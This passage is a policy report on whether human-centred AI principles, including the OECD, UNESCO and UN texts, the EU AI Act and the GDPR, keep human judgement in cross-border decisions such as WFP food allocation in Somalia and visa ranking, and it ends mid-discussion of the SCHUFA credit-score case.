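# Human-centred AI principles and the replacement of human judgement in global decision-making

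## What human-centred AI and global decision-making mean

Human-centred AI is the view that artificial intelligence should serve people, extend their abilities and remain under their control. Since 2019 governments, international organisations and large technology companies have written this view into statements of principle. Most of these are declared principles, which are public statements about the proper use of AI that carry no penalty of their own. They differ from binding duties, which a court, a regulator or a party to a contract can enforce. Meanwhile armies, aid agencies and ministries have begun to use AI in decisions whose effects cross borders. It is still unclear whether a declaration can keep human judgement in those decisions once a machine can produce an answer faster and more cheaply.

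### A decision about food in Somalia

In the spring of 2026, about 6 million people in Somalia, 31 percent of the population, faced hunger at crisis level or worse, according to UN Somalia. *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* (Steinberg, 2026) reported that the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, can reach one in ten of the people in need. WFP has stopped emergency food deliveries in 30 districts for lack of funds, and somebody has to choose which communities come first.

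Committees of experts have traditionally prepared that choice. Between 26 April and 5 May 2026, specialists from the Somali government, UN agencies, charities and technical bodies, 86 in all, took part in the analysis behind *2026 Jilaal Impact IPC Analyses Key Findings and Recommendations* (2026), published by FSNAU, a unit that analyses food security in Somalia. They used the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale whose highest phase is famine. *Somalia Alert May 14, 2026* (2026), from the famine early-warning network FEWS NET, gives the three measures that define famine: at least 20 percent of the population with an extreme food deficit, at least 30 percent of children under five acutely malnourished by weight for height, and at least two deaths a day per 10,000 people. FSNAU found that acute malnutrition among farming and herding families in Burhakaba,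 a district north-west of Mogadishu, stood at 37.1 percent in April, and the analysts warned of famine there in the worst case.

After a classification is made, WFP's staff still have to decide where to send food. In an evaluation of its own methods, WFP (2026) found that donors' earmarks and host governments' positions constrain this choice. Staff must also decide whether to give a little to many people, give an adequate ration to fewer, or combine the two by severity of need. This is a question of value that cannot be answered with a survey, and WFP's *Considerations for prioritising humanitarian assistance* sets out the trade-offs of each option.

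Software now does part of the preparation. HungerMap Live, which WFP relaunched in April 2026, combines data on rainfall, flood risk, market prices, conflict and nutrition. WFP uses AI in the platform to forecast food needs in 16 of the worst-affected countries. Steinberg reports that aid workers used these tools to identify the need in Burhakaba, then provided food to 48,000 people there. The experts' analysis singled out the same district, so it is hard to tell how much the software added. By August the malnutrition rate had fallen to 22.6 percent, but without a comparison district, nobody can tell whether the forecast or even the food itself contributed to the fall.

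WFP's officials insist that the data cannot replace assessment on the ground. If the software also ranked districts, and the budget covered the first ten, an official might compare the list with reports from field staff, ask why a flooded district ranks so low, and move it up. This would be decision support, because a person would form the judgement using material from the machine. If the food simply went to the first ten districts, the machine's output would determine the decision. This would be replacement, even if an official signed the order.

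Designers of such systems describe the official's position by its relation to a "loop". A human in the loop approves each shipment before it leaves. A human on the loop watches the shipments go out and can intervene. A human over the loop only sets the goal, such as the fewest deaths or the most people fed, and reviews the results later. WFP keeps a human in the loop when it looks for people who have registered twice for food. Software compares names and photographs and flags likely duplicates, and WFP writes that a staff member checks the information and decides.

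An official who takes part in a decision can still leave the judgement to an AI system. One way this happens is nominal approval, where the official lacks the time, information or power to decide otherwise. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which can affect even an official who has all three. Human oversight therefore means monitoring an AI system and being able to correct, override or stop it. In debates about weapons, the stricter term "meaningful human control" means that a system responds to human reasons and that investigators can trace its acts to a responsible person.

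The ranked list also reflects an earlier human judgement about what to aim for. A list designed to minimise deaths will differ from one designed to feed the most people, and an official who receives only the order of districts may never learn which aim produced it. WFP's evaluators report that the agency does not systematically collect data on whom it wrongly includes or leaves out, so it would struggle to show whether a list was better or worse than its staff's own choices.

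### From extending thought to a principle of government

In *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans*, Magan Naidoo, WFP's chief data officer, told Mukherjee (2026) that the agency calls its approach "human augmentation, not human replacement". He was describing software that drafts press releases, but the distinction between augmenting and replacing people is more than sixty years old.

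J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, described an early and exact form of human-centred AI in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares a decision. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but the finding explains why he expected so much from handing clerical work to computers.

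Licklider also noted that in some large control systems of his day, operators mainly did what engineers had been unable to automate, and helped the machine more than it helped them. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines". He did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever, because he conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. He estimated that this was perhaps 15 years away, but said it could be 10 or 500. His case for human judgement rested on performance and would no longer hold once machines performed better, so those who now defend a permanent human role need a further reason.

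In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Diplomats came first on his list of professionals who face such problems. He argued for improving the trained person together with their tools, language and working methods. On this account, a ministry that buys good software but neglects training augments its staff's intellect very little. In his main illustration, an architect at a screen tries out a building, asks the computer (his "clerk") for a view from the road, and revises the plan. The computer calculates that a window will dazzle drivers on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

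The idea entered international policy in 2019. In April the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI called for human-centric AI in its ethics guidelines, and in May the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, adopted a recommendation that included human-centred values. The G20 took up the language within weeks. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the UN General Assembly used the word "human-centric" in a resolution of March 2024. Licklider and Engelbart had meant the person at the keyboard, but the later texts also cover citizens, workers and patients, who may never use the system themselves.

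Researchers meanwhile continued the older design tradition. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that engineers can build systems with high automation and high human control at once. If he is right, a principle that requires human control sacrifices little speed or scale. But his argument may not hold for decisions that a machine makes in seconds and by the thousand. Each increase in human control would then mean slower or fewer decisions, and the organisations that declared the principle would have to decide whether to accept that.

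### Three kinds of global decision

In this report, a global decision is one that affects people in several countries and is made by a state, a group of states or an international body. These decision-makers answer to different people, and a promise of human control means something different for each.

A state acting alone can change lives abroad. President Trump cut United States foreign aid after taking office in 2025. WFP's funding fell by about 40 percent that year, and its money for food aid in Afghanistan halved, according to The Straits Times' *UN hopes AI tech can aid the starving as funding collapses*. Carl Skau, the agency's deputy executive director, said that WFP had cut off widowed mothers with many children. Those mothers have no vote in the United States and no ordinary way to appeal. People affected by a state's use of force abroad are in the same position. A rule that keeps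 an American official in charge of such decisions protects human judgement but gives the people affected no part in it.

States also decide jointly, by treaty, resolution or agreed standard. In July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for one such decision, a ban under international law on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, according to Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026). He also complained that most countries have had no say in the decisions about AI that will shape their futures. Where each government must consent, AI will influence the decision mainly through the forecasts and drafts that each delegation relies on, and a government can still refuse to sign.

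Finally, an international body can decide about individuals in many countries through its own staff, as WFP does when it chooses among Somali districts. Its officials answer to an executive board of governments and to donors. The people whose food aid depends on these officials do not appoint or dismiss them, and WFP's evaluators found that communities often lack clear information about how the agency chooses. Adding software could make the process clearer if the agency publishes the criteria, or it could make the agency's choices even harder for staff to explain.

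### Which humans

The most persistent objection to the phrase "human-centred" is that it does not specify whose interests or whose control it means. Hamman, in *Who is the human in human-centred AI?*, asks whether the human is an executive, an assembly-line worker, a farmer in a drought or an islander facing rising seas. In Somalia the candidates would include the official who reads the forecast, the donor who wants proof that money reached the right people, the mother in Burhakaba who received food and the mother in a district where deliveries stopped. A tool can greatly extend the official's abilities without giving either mother any more power.

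A philosophical version of the objection starts from the history of the word "human". Michel Foucault, the French historian of ideas, argued in *The Order of Things* that "man" as an object of knowledge is a recent invention, and other writers have documented how often people have used definitions of the human to exclude others. On this view, a principle that centres "the human" without further detail relies on somebody's idea of a person, usually that of the people who wrote it. The critics add that nobody professes the "machine-centred" approach that human-centred AI is meant to correct, so companies can endorse the label without committing to much.

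The point about cost is hard to answer. The claim that the opposing approach does not exist is weaker, because Licklider had already described working systems in which people were kept on to do the tasks left over from automation. An organisation can build such a system without endorsing the approach.

The UN Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, argues that human choices, not the technology, will determine what AI does to societies. Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London, credits the report with breaking from the fatalism of earlier forecasts (King's Global Affairs, 2026, *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?*). But he objects to its use of "we", because a worker dismissed by an algorithm, or a civilian in a war where AI picks the targets, has no part in the shared choice. By his count,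 the report mentions AI about ten times a page and makes it the grammatical subject about twice a page, while it mentions the firms that finance and design AI only in passing. Yet by the report's own figures, one company makes 92 percent of the chips used to train AI, and three providers hold 67 percent of cloud computing.

Grigera also distinguishes two kinds of augmentation. Some of it widens a worker's discretion, as when an architect tests designs with generative software, an example close to Engelbart's. Much of it narrows discretion, as when a council officer who used to draft replies to residents now approves text that a machine wrote. Both are usually called augmentation, but only the architect still forms the judgement. UNDP's *Where the AI arc bends* does attribute outcomes to institutions, incentives and investment choices, and it raises the questions of whose needs come first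 and whose voices count. Grigera complains that the 2025 authors did not trace such questions back to the owners of the chips, the money and the data.

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) finds a similar gap in official definitions of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but its 2023 revision removed both phrases. The European Union restored "designed to operate" in its 2024 AI Act, but not the reference to human-defined objectives. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel of 40 experts defined AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or who sets them. Salvaggio fears that policies based on such wording will leave out the people accountable for a system.

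Salvaggio has solid evidence that the wording changed, but the effect of the change is less certain. Drafters had a technical reason to drop "human-defined", since a trained system can pursue aims that nobody wrote down. A definition also determines only what a law covers, and other articles of the AI Act place duties on providers and deployers. Salvaggio himself notes that the UN panel elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm.

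Defenders of the common language reply that states cannot write rules together until they share terms. Guterres made a related case in Geneva when he called for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The defenders' best precedent is the OECD's definition, which began in a non-binding recommendation. Five years later, an enforceable European law used most of the definition's revised wording. Looser terms also help diplomacy, because governments that disagree about control of the military or of private firms can still sign the same text and argue about details later.

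But the precedent supports only part of the reply. The wording that passed into law defines an AI system, and lawyers needed it to settle which products the law covers. No comparable definition of "the human" has passed into law. A food agency could adopt every one of these texts and still not know whether the principle protects its official's right to reorder the list, or a Somali family's right to learn why their district was not on it.

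## What the principles require of those who build and use AI

A food agency, an army or a consulate can follow only the operative wording of a principle, the part that requires somebody to do something. Six texts contain most of the operative wording on human control. Three are declarations of principles, issued by the OECD, UNESCO and the United Nations system. The other three are binding law, and they are the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and the European Union's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules.

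### What the declared principles contain

The OECD's principle on human-centred values applies to "AI actors", the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate AI. Under it, they should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and to do so they should adopt safeguards, "such as capacity for human determination", that fit the context and the state of the art. The OECD's commentary equates human determination with a human in the loop. But human determination is only an example, so a company could choose a different safeguard and still claim to follow the principle. In 2024 the OECD's members replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The new wording also covers misuse, but it is arguably weaker, since a person can oversee a system without determining any outcome.

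UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is more specific. It states that whoever chooses an AI method should show that it suits a legitimate aim, respects human rights and has a rigorous scientific basis. People should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them. If the decision affects their rights, they should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision. A human should make the final decision when the outcome is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death. All 193 member states adopted the text, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, but they agreed to apply it only "on a voluntary basis".

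In 2022 the Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of the UN's agencies, endorsed a separate set of ten principles for the use of AI in the UN system. Under these principles, an agency should be able to decide whether to use an AI system in a particular situation, and to override the system's decisions. As a rule, agencies must not cede life-and-death decisions to AI, or other decisions that affect individuals' fundamental rights. This goes further than UNESCO's rule on ceding control, which mentions only life and death. Food is a human right under a 1966 UN covenant, so the agencies' rule plausibly covers a decision to remove a family from a ration list.

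### When people may cede control

UNESCO's text allows people to hand decisions to AI "for reasons of efficacy", but only humans can decide to cede control "in limited contexts". Under the text, an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability.

Suppose that for three months the director of an aid agency lets software decide the order in which trucks leave a warehouse, without human review of each departure. The software would replace human judgement in those decisions. This would still be consistent with UNESCO's text, because a person chose to cede control, the context is narrow, and the director remains answerable for the result. The text therefore protects human judgement about whether to delegate much more than it protects human judgement in each case that follows.

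There are good reasons to draw the line there. Public bodies have long settled routine matters by rules made in advance, and a director who spends a week testing the software may exercise more judgement than a clerk who approves 400 trucks. Requiring someone to think about every output would also rule out harmless uses, such as filters that sort an agency's email.

The difficulty is that UNESCO does not specify how narrow a "limited context" must be, how much better the machine has to perform, or when somebody must review the decision. It also lets "humans" cede control without specifying which ones, so an official can do it on behalf of people who never agreed. And UNESCO allows states to attribute responsibility to "existing legal entities" instead of an individual, so an agency could be responsible for a thousand decisions that none of its staff considered.

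If the same software chose which Somali districts received food, the director would have less freedom. A wrong choice in a famine can kill people, so under UNESCO's passage on life-and-death decisions, a human should make the final decision. Even then, the words "as a rule" allow exceptions to the provision against ceding control, and the text doesn't list them.

### What the treaty and the GDPR add

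The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and only after five have done so. It requires their governments to adopt measures to ensure "adequate" oversight suited to the context and risk. It does not require a human to oversee a particular system, nor does it specify what that person must be able to do.

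The convention's provisions for people who want to challenge a decision are stronger. Where AI has made or "substantially informed" a decision that violates human rights, governments must ensure that the people affected have enough information to contest it and can complain to a competent authority. But this duty applies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require remedies. Governments must report on their measures within two years of joining, and each must appoint an independent body to check compliance. The convention has no court of its own, so a person's chance of enforcing these rights depends largely on national law.

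Article 22 of the GDPR is enforceable but narrower. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

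Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can argue that it does not apply if an official signs each refusal. Data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA is itself a decision when lenders draw strongly on it.

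The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a more cautious practice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation then treats the system as if it were deciding alone and arranges its oversight to match. The EDPS states that this advice offers no legal interpretation.

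### Article 14 and a queue of visa applications

The AI Act is the most detailed of the six texts. One of its aims is to promote "human-centric" AI, but its human oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission expected these to make up 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

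Suppose a company sells a European government a tool that ranks 1,000 visa applications by how likely each applicant is to qualify, and consular officers read from the top. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help authorities examine visa and asylum applications. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* explains that these systems are listed because the people affected are often vulnerable and depend on what the authorities decide. *High risk AI systems*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes an exception for listed systems that do not significantly affect the outcome of a decision. The company might claim this exception, but it would probably fail, because the Act denies it to any system that profiles people, and a tool that scores applicants on their personal data profiles them.

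Article 14 would therefore apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It has to start with the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The obvious risk here is that a qualified applicant is refused. A foreseeable misuse is that a busy officer refuses the bottom 200 applications without reading them.

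The company then chooses measures in proportion to those risks. It can build them into the tool, for example with a screen that hides an applicant's rank until the officer has recorded a first opinion. It can also specify measures for the consulate, such as a second reading of a random sample of low-ranked files. Article 14 allows either kind or both.

The company must also deliver the tool in a way that enables the officers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

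- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong, for instance when it begins to rank everyone from one town near the bottom;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output, so that they can tell whether rank 900 reflects a weak case or a missing page;
- disregard or reverse the rank of any application, or decide not to use the tool;
- stop the tool and leave it in a safe state, which for a queue might mean a return to the order of arrival.

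Article 14 contains one stricter safeguard, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This check does not apply to a ranking tool. EU or national law may also waive it as disproportionate in migration, border control and asylum.

The government has its own duties as the "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces the main one, which is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The government must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first use and register it, although the register's section on migration is closed to the public. Under the text on activeMind.legal,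 it must tell applicants that it uses such a system. A refused applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role. Lawmakers have postponed all of these requirements for visa tools until 2 December 2027, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act places the duty on automation bias on the wrong party. The company must enable officers to remain aware of the bias, but the bias arises in the consulate, and psychological research attributes it partly to motivation and to the way an organisation arranges its work. Officers can also be aware of the bias without resisting it, and a company might claim to comply by printing a warning on the screen. A regulator would struggle to prove that bias occurred, because that requires knowing what an unbiased officer would have decided, and many visa cases have no single right answer. Laux and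 Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. Those standards are late, and in the meantime Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline*.

In the lawmakers' defence, a software company cannot set staffing levels at every consulate, and a fixed number of minutes per file would suit neither a tourist visa nor an asylum claim.

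Ranking causes a further problem that Article 14 handles poorly. The power to override is useful when an officer can look at one output and see that it is wrong, but whether a file's rank is right depends on the other 999 files. An officer who has read the first 50 cannot know whether number 900 belongs among them. To find out, she would have to read the lower-ranked files too, which is the work the government bought the tool to avoid.

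### Seven working requirements

Before using a system, an organisation that wants to follow these texts must decide which decisions it may delegate. Each decision that it keeps for people needs a competent reviewer with usable information, enough time, and the power to reject the system's output without penalty. A named person must answer for the result, and the people affected must have a way to contest it.

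| Requirement | Declared principles (not binding) | Law (binding where it applies) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior decision on what to delegate | UNESCO: humans decide, in limited contexts. UN system: no ceding of life-and-death or fundamental-rights decisions, as a rule | GDPR: solely automated decisions only under a contract, a law or consent. AI Act: impact assessment before first use by public bodies |
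| Competent reviewer | UNESCO: a staff member able to review and correct | AI Act: competence, training, authority and support |
| Usable information | UNESCO and UN system: explainable results | AI Act: reviewers able to understand limits and interpret outputs |
| Enough time | No explicit rule | No explicit rule. "Necessary support" in the AI Act might include it |
| Power to refuse without penalty | UN system: power to override. UNESCO: protection for whistle-blowers | AI Act: power to override, but no protection for using it |
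| Named person who answers | UNESCO and UN system: a person or a legal entity | AI Act and GDPR: mainly the organisation. Council of Europe: each state arranges accountability |
| Way to contest | OECD: information with which to challenge an output. UNESCO: a case put to a designated official | GDPR: human intervention and challenge in some cases. AI Act: explanation and complaint. Council of Europe: information and complaint |

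The empty cells in the table matter because human approval can become nominal where a requirement is missing. If one officer has to clear the 1,000 visa applications in an eight-hour day, she has 29 seconds for each. Even with good training, a clear screen and full legal authority to override the tool, she has no chance to form a judgement. The EDPS notes that operators can deal with unforeseen situations only if they have enough time to react, but no text requires anyone to limit the caseload.

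The legal power to refuse is also of little use to a reviewer who expects to suffer for using it. According to the EDPS, operators may let an output stand because they fear the consequences of overriding it if the system later proves right. An officer can blame the tool for a mistake made by following its ranking, but not for one made by departing from it. Whistle-blower rules protect people who report wrongdoing, which is different from disagreeing with a recommendation.

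Some reviewers have no power to change how an algorithm is used. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The European Union has recently weakened the competence requirement for most uses of AI. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to take measures that help staff develop this understanding, on the ground that the stricter duty burdened smaller firms. Article 26 of the AI Act still requires reviewers of high-risk systems to be competent.

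The requirement to name a person is the one most open to abuse. The EDPS warns that organisations should not add a human to a process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions, and naming the officer who has 29 seconds per file would do that. The sensible person to name is whoever chose the tool and set the caseload, because that person could have made both choices differently.

### Decisions outside the rules

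The gaps are widest for the decisions with the gravest effects. Neither of the two binding texts written specifically for AI, the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, covers an army's choice of targets. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it would apply if a government used the same software to screen asylum seekers. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments also exclude activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law.

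There are legal reasons for this. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. International humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, applies to an attack whatever software the planners used. But humanitarian law has no equivalent of Article 14's list of what a reviewer must be able to do, and states have not agreed on a treaty that would add one for autonomous weapons.

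Another gap concerns decisions about groups. Article 22 of the GDPR protects an individual, and most of the AI Act's high-risk uses in public administration involve assessing individuals. A European aid ministry that used AI to rank Somali districts would not be assessing any identified person, so it would probably have none of the duties in Article 14 of the AI Act, although its ranking could affect far more people than a visa queue. The same is probably true of a forecast used to decide whether a poor country receives a loan.

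International organisations are also largely beyond the reach of national courts. WFP has its headquarters in Rome, inside the EU, but a UN convention of 1946 gives the United Nations immunity from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 and nearly 10,000 people died, Haitian families sued in New York, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the UN's immunity. The convention requires the UN to provide other ways to settle private disputes, but the UN had already refused to consider the families' claims.

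Without immunity, a government that disliked an agency's choices could use its own courts to freeze food stocks or dictate who receives them. But immunity is not always complete. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, has no more immunity under American statute than a foreign government has, which allows some lawsuits over commercial activity. The Indian villagers who won that ruling, in a dispute over a power station, later lost their case because it had too little connection with the United States.

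The EU has shown that a body created by several states can accept outside control of its AI. Its own agencies fall under the AI Act and must register their high-risk systems, and the EDPS can fine them. WFP has no such regulator, so enforcing the UN's 2022 principles there depends on its managers and the governments on its executive board.

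## How to tell support for human judgement from its replacement

To find out who formed the judgement behind a decision, it helps to ask what else the official could have decided, and on what grounds. Her signature does not show this, so one has to look at the work done before she signs.

### Four stages of a decision

Engineers have long described automation with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person works without help. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, and at level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the person. The scale mainly describes choosing and acting, and covers little of the work that prepares a choice.

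*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An agency that monitors hunger might collect rainfall and price data without human help, let analysts correct a computer's forecast, leave the choice of districts to a committee, and pay suppliers automatically.

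The model's first test of such an arrangement is its effect on staff, including their workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the software and the harm a wrong action could do come second. By this standard, a design can be bad even if the software is accurate, because staff may no longer know what to do when it fails.

A person can also keep complete control over the final choice but lose much of the judgement at an earlier stage. Suppose 20 countries ask an agency for food. Software scores the severity of each crisis and shows the director only the top five, and she divides the budget among them as she likes. The other 15 countries would receive nothing, and nobody would have considered them. An auditor who examined only how the director divided the budget would find no automation. If the surveys behind the score left out refugees, the director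 could not discover this from the five countries on her screen.

A physician made a similar complaint about clinical software in the interview study *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*. A doctor can reject the treatment the software suggests, but the software does not then show the alternatives.

No director can read everything about 20 countries, so some narrowing is unavoidable. Human assistants also choose what goes into a briefing, but the director can ask them what they left out and why. Software can offer something close to this if it lists the 15 excluded countries with their scores and the data behind those scores.

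The stages help identify where a system may have replaced human judgement, but they do not measure how much judgement is left. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels-of-automation frameworks predict much about how people perform in complex workplaces.

### High automation and high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that engineers can combine high automation with high human control. His claim began as a criticism of the ten-level scale, which he says taught designers to expect a loss of control with every gain in automation. He quotes Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Shneiderman replaces the scale's single line with a chart that has automation on one axis and human control on the other. In his view, designers should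 often, but not always, aim for high levels of both.

One of his examples is a pump that delivers pain relief after surgery. A simple drip gives every patient a fixed dose. A more automated pump could set doses using body sensors, but the sensors do not measure the pain a patient feels. In the design he recommends, the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, and software works out a suitable dose and prevents an overdose. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps for failures.

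The claim holds here because the patient knows something the machine cannot measure, and the trigger lets her act on it. She also finds out fairly soon whether the dose has worked. But she controls only when to ask for a dose, and the software sets the amount.

It fails for a weapon that defends against incoming missiles. Shneiderman groups defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers, which must act too quickly for anyone to intervene. Commanders can test such a weapon and decide where and when to switch it on, but no screen or button can give them control over each shot. One of his examples of excessive autonomy is the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War.

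The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were a different kind of failure. The aircraft's automatic flight control software relied on a single sensor. Boeing did not mention the software in the pilots' manual or train pilots to switch to manual override. Boeing could have given pilots more control without removing the automation, so the crashes support Shneiderman's advice to designers.

Dividing an aid budget takes days or weeks, which leaves time for human control. Shneiderman notes that in medicine, finance and law there may be time to reflect on a recommendation and consult colleagues. Getting feedback is harder. A photographer whose phone camera focuses on a bush sees the mistake and taps on the person behind it, but an official who approves a budget may wait months to learn who went hungry. Shneiderman also calls for objective measures of control, which researchers had yet to develop. Without them,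 a buyer has no agreed way to check a supplier's claim that a system offers high human control.

### What happens to the person's skill

The right to override a system is less useful if the people who hold it can no longer do the work themselves. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) classifies uses of technology by their effect on human thinking. Enhancement is beneficial, as with the abacus, which improves mental arithmetic and teaches a new skill. Replacement is neutral, as when an adult who can already add uses a calculator. Displacement is harmful because it erodes skill and hides the people whose labour the system depends on. Guest's example is the electronic computer, which took over from the women who calculated flight paths by hand at NASA.

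Guest's neutral "replacement" is not the same as the replacement of judgement, which can cost lives.

The typology is useful because it classifies people's relationships with tools rather than the tools themselves. A calculator that is harmless to an adult displaces the skill of a child who has not yet learned to add. Similarly, an analyst with 20 years of experience might use a hunger forecast to check her own estimate, while a new colleague who has never made an estimate simply reports the forecast. Both have the right to reject the forecast, but if the agency hires only people like the newcomer, in time nobody there will have grounds to do so.

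Guest goes further and classes image generation, chatbot companionship and writing essays with language models as displacement in every case. This is hard to reconcile with the calculator example, in which the result depended on what the user could already do. Guest's evidence is also limited to worked examples, so it cannot show how quickly an office loses its skills.

### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons used the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) begin by observing that a person can be in the loop and control very little, for instance if the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the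 process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. To test for this, they consider what would happen if the facts were different, an approach they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a system that checks a target for children must report them if and only if they are there.

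Correct results are therefore not enough, because a system can reach them for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An aid formula based on rainfall could have the same defect. It would send food to the right places while drought was the main cause of hunger, but would miss a famine caused by a blockade in a wet year.

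The second condition, tracing, is that investigators can follow the outcome back to at least one person who designed or used the system and properly understood its moral significance. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible, because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. For the same reason, an aid director should find out before the first emergency whether her staff can change how the software divides the money.

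The reasons a system responds to may be those of designers, lawmakers or others further removed from its use, rather than those of its operator. An automatic system could therefore be under meaningful human control, and requiring a person to sign off on every output might not be enough to establish such control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad goals.

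They leave open whose reasons are relevant, since this depends on moral and political views. In a global decision, that question is often the main thing in dispute. A donor may want proof of delivery, a host government may want food sent to loyal regions, and the aid agency may want to reach the hungriest people first. A formula can track one of these aims perfectly and ignore the others.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work by Sterz and others. A manager will find these easier to check. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. However, these conditions apply only to the overseer, so checking them would not reveal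 that the software had dropped 15 countries from the list before she saw it.

### How courts and regulators look past a signature

Lawyers face the same problem when a company claims that a human made the decision. The leading European case began when a German lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

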